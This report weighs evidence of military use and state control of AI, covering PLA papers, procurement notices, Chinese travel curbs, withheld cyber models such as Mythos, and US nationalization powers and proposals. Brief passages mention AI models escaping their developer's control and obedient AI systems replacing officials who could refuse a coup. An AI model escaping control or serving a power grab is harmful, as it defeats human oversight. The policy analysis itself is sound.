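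The best-known misreading of a Chinese military paper concerns ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. In a June 2024 paper, a group that included researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science described building it on an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogue records. The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured performance or say whether the chatbot had entered service. Reuters reported on the paper that November, and Meta responded that any PLA use of its models was unauthorized.

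The ChatBIT paper was good evidence that researchers at a PLA institute could adapt a foreign open-weight model for military work and that Meta's license had not stopped them. People have since cited ChatBIT as proof that the Chinese military uses Llama, but the paper was weak evidence that any officer had relied on the model's answers. A request for ChatBIT by name, or a contract to maintain it, would have been much stronger evidence of use.

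Academics at military universities, like academics elsewhere, need publications for promotion, and a fashionable model makes a paper easier to publish. The Jamestown Foundation collected several doubtful claims about DeepSeek. One paper puts its size at about one-eighth of GPT-4's, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Another, as Jamestown summarizes it, considers DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones and recommends the "more compact" V3. The two models are the same size, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model.

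The critical passages in these papers are more credible because the researchers gain less from them. They reported that V3 sometimes produced unstable or high-risk suggestions, including "over-aggressive target assignments", and that tests had used small samples. This suggests that people in the PLA's research system have at least considered DeepSeek for assigning targets, but it is also a reason to doubt that the PLA has delegated target assignment to the model.

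Some academic work leads to a military purchase. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, describes an idea from Shanghai Jiao Tong University for a maritime "kill web", a network linking sensors to weapons. Six days later, the military announced that the university had won a contract to build it. Six days is too short for a normal tender, so the PLA had probably planned the purchase before the idea became public. When a paper describes a usable system, it is therefore worth checking for contracts awarded to the institution behind it.

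### What suppliers advertise

In February 2025, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle it said could carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometers per hour. Baptista and Potkin report that Party officials promoted it as powered by DeepSeek, whose sudden fame early that year gave Chinese technology companies a reason to mention it. A language model could interpret a commander's instructions or plan a route, but steering at that speed would more likely depend on other software. The announcement is evidence that Norinco connected DeepSeek to the vehicle in some way, but weaker evidence that the vehicle needed it.

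A "DeepSeek contract" can also be a contract for computers. Jamestown lists Shanxi 100 Trust among the main private winners of DeepSeek-related PLA work, but the company's defense contracts that it describes are all for AI hardware, mostly with Huawei processors. The PLA banned this coal-belt company from bidding for a year because it had submitted false documents, which is another reason to check a supplier's claims against the notice itself. The House committees' report describes a similar case from January 2026, when the military wanted servers for a command system that could run either DeepSeek or Qwen, and the seller of such a server may have needed only a few hours to install both models.

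Installing DeepSeek was a national trend in China in 2025, and many civilian offices did it too. A defense supplier's installation alone therefore does little to show whether the supplier was pursuing a serious military project or just updating its software.

### Missing and disappearing records

The largest gap in the public record is classified purchasing. A system that helped choose targets in a war over Taiwan is among the least likely to appear on a public website, so the published notices probably overrepresent office tools, experiments and purchases from small companies. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes detailed requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional defense industry, which already has its own channels.

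The public record is also shrinking. The 9,000 requests behind the 2026 study are no longer online, and the study omits citations to individual documents because of their sensitivity. Other researchers can request the sources but can't look up a notice themselves to check the translation. The study is still the best available account of what the PLA has asked for, but readers have to trust it on details such as whether 目标 meant a target or an object.

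An analyst who finds an important notice should immediately save the full Chinese text, the date and the project number. The award may appear under the same number months later, when the original request is no longer available.

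## Imposed secrecy, restricted models and travel limits

The PLA can take its own procurement requests offline. When an AI company stops publishing, withholds a model or keeps its engineers from traveling, it is harder to tell whether a government is responsible, because companies also do these things to protect their business.

Five questions help distinguish a state order from a company's own caution: who gave the order, under what law, whom it binds, who is exempt, and what penalty follows. A company protects its trade secrets mainly through contracts with its staff and partners, and it can waive that protection. It cannot lift a state order, which can also bind people who never signed a contract. The penalty is the least useful clue, because stealing trade secrets is a crime in both the United States and China.

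A clear state order is evidence of state control, but it may have nothing to do with the military, because governments also stop technology from leaving the country to gain a commercial advantage.

### Travel limits in China

The earliest of the recent reports described advice rather than a ban. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to stay away from the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* attributes the warnings to officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province. The Kyabram Free Press adds that executives who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met. All three accounts retell the Journal's article, so they count as one report.

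The DeepSeek case, from March 2025, is less clear. According to NDTV, The Information reported that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, was holding the passports of key research staff. The report cited three anonymous sources, according to The Verge Today's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*, and gave the aim as protecting information that "could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". That phrase fits either a company policy or a state order. The Decoder notes that nobody had confirmed which it was, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected.

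The state's role is much clearer in the case of Manus, an AI agent startup. Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning commission summoned two of its founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, and questioned them about foreign investment rules. Officials then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report citing three people. The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* reports that they could still travel within China.

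On April 27 the commission announced an order to undo the sale. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, a state media account in Global Times, confirms the order. The travel limits ended after the sale was undone. In October a source told Lianhe Zaobao that both men were free to leave (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, 2026). Xiao was already in Singapore on September 28, when Manus released a new version of its agent.

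Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that government agencies had begun a broader policy of requiring selected people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any trip abroad (The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Officials chose them for their importance to the country rather than their seniority or employer. Some engineers had previously only had to report their trips. In September, Bloomberg reported that some spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Both Bloomberg reports rely on unnamed people, and the industry ministry responded to neither, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

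The only published rule is a regulation that took effect on September 15. Premier Li Qiang signed it in July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar citizens from leaving China if they have broken technology export rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for this ban.

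The legal basis for the approval list that Bloomberg described is unknown. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analyzed the regulation, write that it creates no new general system of exit approval and that officials may not restrict people solely because of their occupation or employer. The people on the list had apparently broken no rule, so the regulation doesn't account for it.

| Case | Who gave the order | Legal basis | Whom it binds | Sourcing |
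| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice against US travel, 2025 | Local officials | None known | Leading founders and researchers | One newspaper, unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek passports, 2025 | Unknown | None known | Some research staff | One outlet, three unnamed sources |
| Manus founders, 2026 | The state planning commission | A review of foreign investment | Two people | One newspaper's three unnamed sources, and another's source on the lifting |
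| Approval for trips, 2026 | Unnamed agencies | None known | Selected staff and some relatives | One news agency, unnamed sources |
| Exit regulation, 2026 | The State Council | The regulation itself | Citizens who break technology-export rules | Official text |

Officials must normally give a barred person written reasons, but Article 6 lets them withhold the reasons when giving them could affect national security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that only actual cases will show outsiders how China applies the rules (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). If officials use the exception often, many of those cases may never become public.

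### Rival explanations for the limits

| Explanation | What it predicts | Fit with the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of detention abroad | Limits on trips to the United States and countries that might extradite to it | Good for the 2025 advice, poor for limits on all foreign travel |
| Fear of poaching | Limits on people who know how to train models, and on whatever would help them emigrate | Good for the rules on relatives |
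| Fear of technology leaving by sale | Limits on founders that end when the deal does | Very good for Manus |
| Secret military work | Limits that follow a project and continue after a person changes jobs | No direct evidence |

The fear of detention has a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's finance chief at Washington's request. The Journal reported that Chinese officials worried about executives becoming bargaining chips. But this fear would not explain a requirement to get approval for a holiday in a friendly country.

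Poaching explains the rules on families better. A researcher's spouse probably knows little about training models, but a researcher whose family is in China is more likely to come back. Travel limits don't stop domestic rivals from hiring researchers, though, and DeepSeek has lost people this way. 이 reports in *20억달러 인수 뒤집고 출국까지 통제… 중국의 AI 인재 ‘방어전’*, a Korean newspaper article, that ByteDance hired a main researcher behind DeepSeek's R1 model and Tencent hired another early researcher. ByteDance has responded to similar losses with a new form of share-based pay.

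The travel limits on Manus's founders closely fit the explanation about sales, because they began during the review and ended once Meta no longer owned the company. Beijing also routinely bars people who may be under investigation from leaving the country (Fortune, 2026), so the ban alone doesn't suggest that the founders knew state secrets.

China's export rules also fit this explanation. In October 2026 the government proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of some of the largest or best-performing models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on infrastructure and defense industries. But the draft exempts open-source technology, and a government that considered these models military secrets would be unlikely to let companies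 publish them online.

The travel limits don't cover the whole industry. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* describes founders who still move to Singapore, but more discreetly. Some founders already there cited reported restrictions on relatives as a reason not to return.

Military secrecy could still explain the restrictions on particular people. China has long restricted the travel of its nuclear scientists, and a few AI researchers may be in a similar position. A travel ban would be better evidence of military secrecy if no sale was pending and the researcher had no foreign job offer, especially if colleagues on the same project faced the same ban and all of them stopped publishing.

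### American rules on staff and research

US officials can restrict who learns about some technologies, but they have little power to classify research that a company has paid for itself.

Stricter screening of foreign staff is weak evidence of a state order, because companies have their own reasons to vet them. In March 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had stepped up screening because of Chinese espionage.

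A job limited to US citizens is more informative. Federal law generally bars employers from rejecting permanent residents or refugees because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. If a developer reserves a team for citizens, it probably has such a requirement, most likely a security clearance.

Export rules also apply inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, this legally counts as an export to the colleague's country (a "deemed export"), and the company may need a license from the Commerce Department. Permanent residents and published material are exempt. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The rule is a state restriction, but it also covers many civilian products.

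Deemed-export rules have mattered more for chip designs than for models. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most heavily trained closed models, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A revived version could keep some foreign researchers from accessing a model's weights even if no military project were involved.

Invention secrecy orders are closer to military secrecy. Under a 1951 law, defense agencies can have the patent office order an inventor to keep a patent application secret for a year at a time. An inventor who discloses it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. According to FAS figures, about 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, many of them on government-funded work. An order covering a frontier developer's invention would be strong evidence that an agency saw a security risk in publishing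 it. But outsiders would probably never see the order, and developers can avoid the system by keeping a training method as a trade secret instead of patenting it.

Under the presidential order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. They could classify the results of a Pentagon contract, but normally not a method that OpenAI developed with its own money. Nuclear weapons data is the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it even if a private person works it out alone. A similar law for AI would be far better evidence of imposed secrecy than a lack of published papers.

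### Who received the withheld models

Anthropic restricted Mythos, its model with unusually strong cyber abilities, before the government did. In April 2026 the company limited a preview version to about 40 organizations because it considered the model too dangerous for a broad release, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. By late June, Anthropic was restoring access for selected organizations after getting the US government's permission, Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

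The NSA was one of the early users of Mythos, two sources told Axios, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had already excluded Anthropic. TechRadar's *US security agency still using Mythos despite ban* reports that neither the Pentagon nor the NSA commented. Business Today's *Despite blacklist, NSA is reportedly using Anthropic’s Mythos* says it was unclear what the agency did with the model.

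The NSA's involvement doesn't show whether the use was defensive, since the agency both spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones. The model's work can also look the same in both cases, because attackers and defenders both look for flaws in software. Defenders have the flaws fixed, while attackers keep them secret and exploit them. It is more useful to know whose network the model examined and who received the results.

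According to a June report relayed by Ferreira (2026) in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the NSA was using Mythos for offense and about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026), also from June, describes a defensive use. A US official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during an authorized test.

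If the first report is right, Mythos supported cyber operations (level 1), and the embedded engineers would suggest more than a brief trial. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations by January, so this use wouldn't mean that the company had given in to the department. The terms on which the NSA got Mythos are not public.

| Body | Reported access in 2026 | Purpose | Evidence |
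| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSA | Mythos Preview, by April | Unclear | Two unnamed sources |
| NSA | Mythos, by June, with Anthropic engineers | Offense | One press report |
| US government testers | Mythos, by June | Defense | A US official |
| UK AI Security Institute and intelligence services | Mythos Preview, by April | Unclear | Axios |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra before release | Safety testing | The institute's own results |

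DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a newer version of the model, in June. Two weeks earlier, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, had found that technology leaders at federal agencies lacked clear directions on how to get and use Mythos. These reports are better evidence that the White House controlled who could use the model than that it had a military plan for it.

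OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but withheld some of its functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in September 2026 that the company would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Before the release, the UK institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web. That access was for evaluation, and it is unclear whether any military body has the full functions for its own operations. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon excludes the NSA but not US Cyber Command.

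A developer may withhold a model because it is worried about misuse, is short of computing power or wants the product to seem more impressive. Military customers could benefit from the restriction without having caused it. If Anthropic had withdrawn Mythos from every civilian customer but kept supplying the NSA, that would have been much stronger evidence of a military purpose.

### What the silence of the physicists revealed

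Scientists have sometimes kept dangerous work secret before any government ordered them to. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realized that nuclear fission might make a bomb possible and urged colleagues to withhold their results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the attempt failed. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organized a committee that reviewed papers before publication, and American journals agreed to hold back sensitive ones. The US Army did not take charge of the bomb project until 1942.

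In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through Western journals and noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from their silence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin.

Flyorov's inference was a good one because physicists had been eagerly publishing on fission and had few other reasons to stop all at once. AI developers have many other reasons to withhold research. In March 2023 OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers to protect its commercial lead.

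Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose leading researchers would go silent in 90% of cases where a state had started a secret program. If they would go silent in only 5% of cases without one, as might have been true of physicists in 1940, the likelihood ratio is 18, and a 20% prior probability of a secret program rises to 82%. If commercial caution would silence them in 60% of cases without a program, the ratio is 1.5, and the same prior rises to only 27%.

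The timing and subject of a halt in publication can help show its cause. Rival companies that withhold research for commercial reasons should do so at different times and hold back whatever is most profitable. If researchers at several competing companies stopped publishing on one narrow subject in the same month and withdrew papers that conferences had already accepted, a common cause would be much more likely. That cause might be a state order or an agreement among the researchers themselves, like the one physicists made in 1940 to withhold fission research.

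## Signs that a state is taking over AI development

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942, and by 1947 the federal government owned nearly all of the country's nuclear industry. People who call for or warn against the nationalization of AI often have this history in mind, but many also use the word for much weaker measures. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer distinguishes "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies, from a "soft" kind that includes equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. Because a small shareholding and an army takeover leave very different public evidence, it is more useful to look for separate steps than for nationalization as a whole.

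| Step | What the state gains | What outsiders could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory testing | Knowledge of a model before its release | A law, and a testing agency with staff and a budget |
| Power to block | A veto over training, release or internal use | An order, a court filing, or a model that customers suddenly can't reach |
| Priority orders | First claim on a company's output | Very little, except delays for other customers |
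| Shareholding | Dividends, plus whatever votes or vetoes the terms include | A company filing |
| Officials inside the company | Knowledge of its plans, and perhaps a say in them | Announcements of board seats or resident inspectors |
| Control of computing power | A choice of who can train what | Rules for allocating chips, power and land |
| Merger of projects | One research program instead of several | Rival teams moving to one site, and products ending |
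| Ownership or command | The final decision on what to train and for whom | A law, payments to shareholders, new management |

Only the last step is full nationalization. A government can take the steps in any order, and can take all of them for civilian reasons.

### What a president can order

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, mainly lets the government put a priority rating on a contract, which the company must then fill ahead of its other work. The Pentagon rates roughly 300,000 orders a year, many of them for ordinary parts, so a rated order for AI services would be almost no evidence of a takeover. A higher rating, called DX, would be stronger evidence because the Pentagon reserves it for a few programs, such as missile submarines.

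The act is less suited to changing a product. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. The government could therefore probably require a developer to supply more of a model it already sells. It would have a weaker case for demanding a retrained version, or a model that the developer uses only internally. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of demand.

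Other parts of the act let the government pay companies to expand production and require them to provide information. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the second power to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The act no longer lets the government seize anything. The 1950 version allowed the president to requisition materials and facilities, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers are also temporary. The last long renewal, passed in 2018, ran until September 30, 2025, and the powers have since depended on further extensions. An analyst who reads about a new threat to use the act should first check whether it is in force.

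The Supreme Court's 1952 ruling on steel mills would be an obstacle to a president who tried to seize an AI developer without authorization from Congress. In April of that year, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. In the concurring opinion that later courts have relied on most, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes and decided against it.

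The ruling doesn't prevent nationalization if Congress approves it, although the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. A bill that funds compensation would therefore be a far better sign than a presidential speech. A change of owner might also be hard to notice inside the company. In 1952 the government asked the steel companies' own presidents to keep running the mills on its behalf.

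### The block on two models

The furthest documented step toward state control in the United States is a temporary restriction on release. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from any foreign national, inside or outside the country, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers, so Americans also lost access for the 18 days until the department lifted the order on June 30.

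The department cited national security, which is broader than military use, and even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month. But the episode is good evidence that the government can already stop a release without owning shares in the developer.

### Proposals for testing and blocking

Proposals often give the government power to test models but not to block their release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to evaluate models before release. The center could not stop a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed a deadline. With too few staff, the center would have little effect. The arrangement President Trump ordered in June 2026 is weaker still because developers take part voluntarily.

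Anthropic has asked for the government to have the power to block AI models, but its proposal changed during the fall. In October it circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this threshold is very high and that the bill covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The Commerce Department would also need a ruling from a federal court in Washington, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic предложила запретить властям США блокировать ИИ-модели без решения суда* (2026).

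The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. It would give the state a new power but limit which agencies could use it. That limit may have appealed to a company in court against the Pentagon as much as the power appealed to Congress. The draft may not undo the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, which stops purchases rather than development.

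Anthropic's chief executive went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The test would be "unacceptable risk", which sounds much looser than the October draft's count of deaths and dollars. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before anyone used it to develop its successors.

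Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that developers share standards and accept limits on how far AI surpasses human intelligence. It would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The essay says that society must decide where the limits belong, but it doesn't propose giving the government power to enforce them. On the scale of state control, this proposal could leave every developer an ordinary supplier, whereas Anthropic was asking for compulsion.

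Both companies gave safety as their reason. Congress was considering similar bills, including a Senate proposal that would allow a block to be challenged in court and a House "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let officials order a shutdown, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). A ban would be a severe form of state control, but it would work against military use unless it exempted the Pentagon.

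A safety power can still help a military get what it wants. An agency that can hold back a product worth billions of dollars could approve it only if the developer accepts a contract clause for "any lawful use". A condition unrelated to the risk the agency is supposed to assess would be a sign of this. The October draft requires court approval, which would make such a condition harder to impose and easier for outsiders to discover.

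Voluntary pauses can also look like state orders. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model until at least January and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Without Amodei's essay, an outsider who noticed the idle computers might have suspected that the government had ordered the pause.

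### Equity stakes

Thierer reports that in the spring of 2026 senior officials held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about giving the federal government a share of the companies or their profits. Trump spoke about equity stakes in June. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that by early July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies.

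These proposals are mainly about revenue, and dividends from a sovereign fund's stake would do little to help an army direct a developer's research. The size of a stake is also a poor guide to control, and the shareholder agreement matters more. The US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without a seat on the board. That year it also got a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which has hardly any economic value but carries vetoes over decisions such as moving the headquarters. Some of the 1% stakes that Chinese state bodies hold come with a board seat. An agreement that let the government choose a developer's research projects or customers would deserve close attention.

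Thierer objects that if the government co-owns AI companies, officials will have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers general taxes and regulations. A government that owns shares might also become reluctant to regulate, because a safety rule that cut the company's profits would also cut the government's returns. In that case the stake could give the company more influence over the state.

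### The accord, the Force and the Genesis Mission

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 gives the government no new power. Six companies agreed to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a line from the accord that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If that happens, Amodei's embedded evaluators could become more like officials inside the company. He compares them to bank supervision, and the government stations its own examiners in the largest banks.

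Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. It coordinates federal policy, consults companies and the public, and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report would be due around February 1, 2027. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the force will not work as a research laboratory, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* adds that the administration isn't presenting it as a conventional regulator. The published descriptions include no power to test or block a model or to place an order.

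The members of the Super Intelligence Force have powers through their other jobs. Jay Clayton, who heads it, is the director of national intelligence. Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the others as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group could become important if it coordinated an investigation, a large defense purchase and security conditions aimed at one developer. But its membership is only weak evidence that it will do so, since almost any federal body on AI would include the Pentagon.

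The Genesis Mission comes closest to a state project. Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025 told the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use it to train scientific models and run AI agents. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during World War II. A month later, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

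The mission pools the government's own computing power, not the developers', and the companies joined by agreement. Its stated purposes include national security, energy and faster science. The Department of Energy also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, so some of the platform's work could well be military. Simulating an old warhead would be military work, but it wouldn't mean the state had taken over a company.

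| Event | Step | Main stated purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Control of computing power, but only the government's own | Industrial policy and science, with some security work |
| Commerce order, June 2026 | Power to block, used for 18 days | National security |
| Talks and remarks on stakes, spring and June 2026 | Shareholding, proposed | Revenue |
| OpenAI's 5% idea, July 2026 | Shareholding, proposed | Revenue |
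| White House accord, September 2026 | None, since the audits are voluntary | Safety |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | None, since it coordinates and reports | Industrial policy |
| Anthropic's proposal, November 2026 | Mandatory testing and power to block, proposed | Safety |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | None, since it asks for shared limits | Safety |

None of the eight has military use as its main stated purpose. Officials could be hiding one, as they did in 1942.

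### What outsiders could have seen in the 1940s

The planners of the atomic bomb project first meant to call it the Laboratory for the Development of Substitute Materials. General Leslie Groves, who soon took command, thought the name would make people curious, and the Army chose "Manhattan Engineer District" because the project's offices were in New York.

The Manhattan Project could disguise its names more easily than its sites. The Army bought tens of thousands of acres in Tennessee and moved families off the land, and by 1945 a town of about 75,000 people stood there. The Army spread the project's cost, about $2 billion, across vague budget lines. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington state but dropped the matter at the secretary of war's request. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper columnist described the secret laboratory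 at Los Alamos and named its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, but had only rumors about what it was making.

An outsider could have learned that the government was building something enormous without learning what it was. The physicists' silence was the best clue to its purpose, and it would have been a much stronger clue to someone who also knew about the construction.

The takeover that followed happened openly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission ownership of the material for bombs and the plants that made it, and the commission replaced the Army on January 1, 1947. Companies such as General Electric still ran plants under contract. The work was no less military under civilian ownership, because the commission went on producing weapons. A civilian agency in charge of a future AI project would therefore be weak evidence that the project was peaceful.

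The comparison with AI is limited because there was no commercial nuclear industry in 1942, so nobody lost a product when the Army took over. A frontier AI developer has millions of customers. If the state redirected most of the developer's computing power, many of them would notice slower service, missing releases or a canceled contract, though they might blame a chip shortage.

### The case for a government project

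In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that startups can't protect a superintelligent model from Chinese spies. He expects the US government to start some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks it could do this without seizing the companies, by working with them as the Pentagon works with Lockheed Martin, while their best researchers move to a secure site.

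In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought are less sure that centralization would improve security. A single project could have better protection, but it would also be a more attractive target. The Manhattan Project had military guards and isolated sites, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its bomb design to the Soviet Union.

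Aschenbrenner's other main argument is about democratic control. He trusts elected leaders, courts and the military chain of command more than a company's chief executive to control a technology that could decide wars. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a single project would remove the rivals who could check it, which is the main reason they tentatively oppose one. Forethought's later work on coups explains that leaders who want to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse, but AI systems that obey one person might replace them. Private developers could misuse such systems too, so the argument is stronger against a project with one person in charge than against government involvement in general.

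In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cited rivalry with China in recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental work. It wanted long-term contracts for developers and cloud companies, and a DX rating for the items they need. Critics pointed out that the commission offered little evidence of a similar project in China. If China had no such project, an American one might prompt it to start one.

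*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is mainly concerned with escalation. They argue that China would respond if the United States were building a decisive weapon. It could steal the models, sabotage training or, in the worst case, attack the data centers. A large secret site in the desert would be provocative and easy to find. Skeptics reply that rivals may not know how close a project is to success, and that sabotage might only delay it. A private developer with the same lead might alarm China just as much. The risk of escalation is probably greater if a general runs the project, because China would have less reason to believe its aim was commercial.

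Thierer thinks a state project would be slow as well as dangerous. Competing companies try many ideas and drop the bad ones, while officials have to choose among them in advance. The Manhattan Project is a partial counterexample, since it pursued several ways of making bomb material at once and produced a weapon in about three years. But it made one product for one customer, whereas AI developers fund much of their research by selling to the public. A closed government project would need another source of money.

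Some merger proposals have had nothing to do with war. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, so that developers would have less reason to neglect safety. Such a project would be a very strong sign of state control. An analyst would have to look at its members, its budget and who received the model to tell whether it was also military.

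### Chinese equivalents

China has taken over private industry before. By 1956 it had turned most private firms into joint enterprises with the state, and paid the former owners a fixed 5% a year on their capital. Around the same time, its nuclear program began as a state project, and a Party commission under Premier Zhou Enlai directed it from 1962.

One sign of a state takeover would be a merger of several private developers into one state-run laboratory. Their researchers would report to that laboratory, and the companies would stop releasing competing models. A state-run laboratory alone would not be a new sign, because China already has several, and they have existed alongside DeepSeek and Alibaba without absorbing them. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, for instance, helped Huawei train an early version of its PanGu language model in 2021.

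Pooled computing power also needs careful interpretation. Since 2022 the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program has encouraged data centers in China's west, where power is cheaper, and connected them with users in the east. This is mostly industrial policy. The same is true of an order, reported by Reuters in November 2025, that required state-funded data centers to stop using foreign AI chips. The order restricted the centers' choice of chips but not which models they trained. If the government took chips from Alibaba and ByteDance and assigned them to one training run, that would be much closer to state command. If the Central Military Commission, which runs the PLA, funded the run, a military purpose would be likely.

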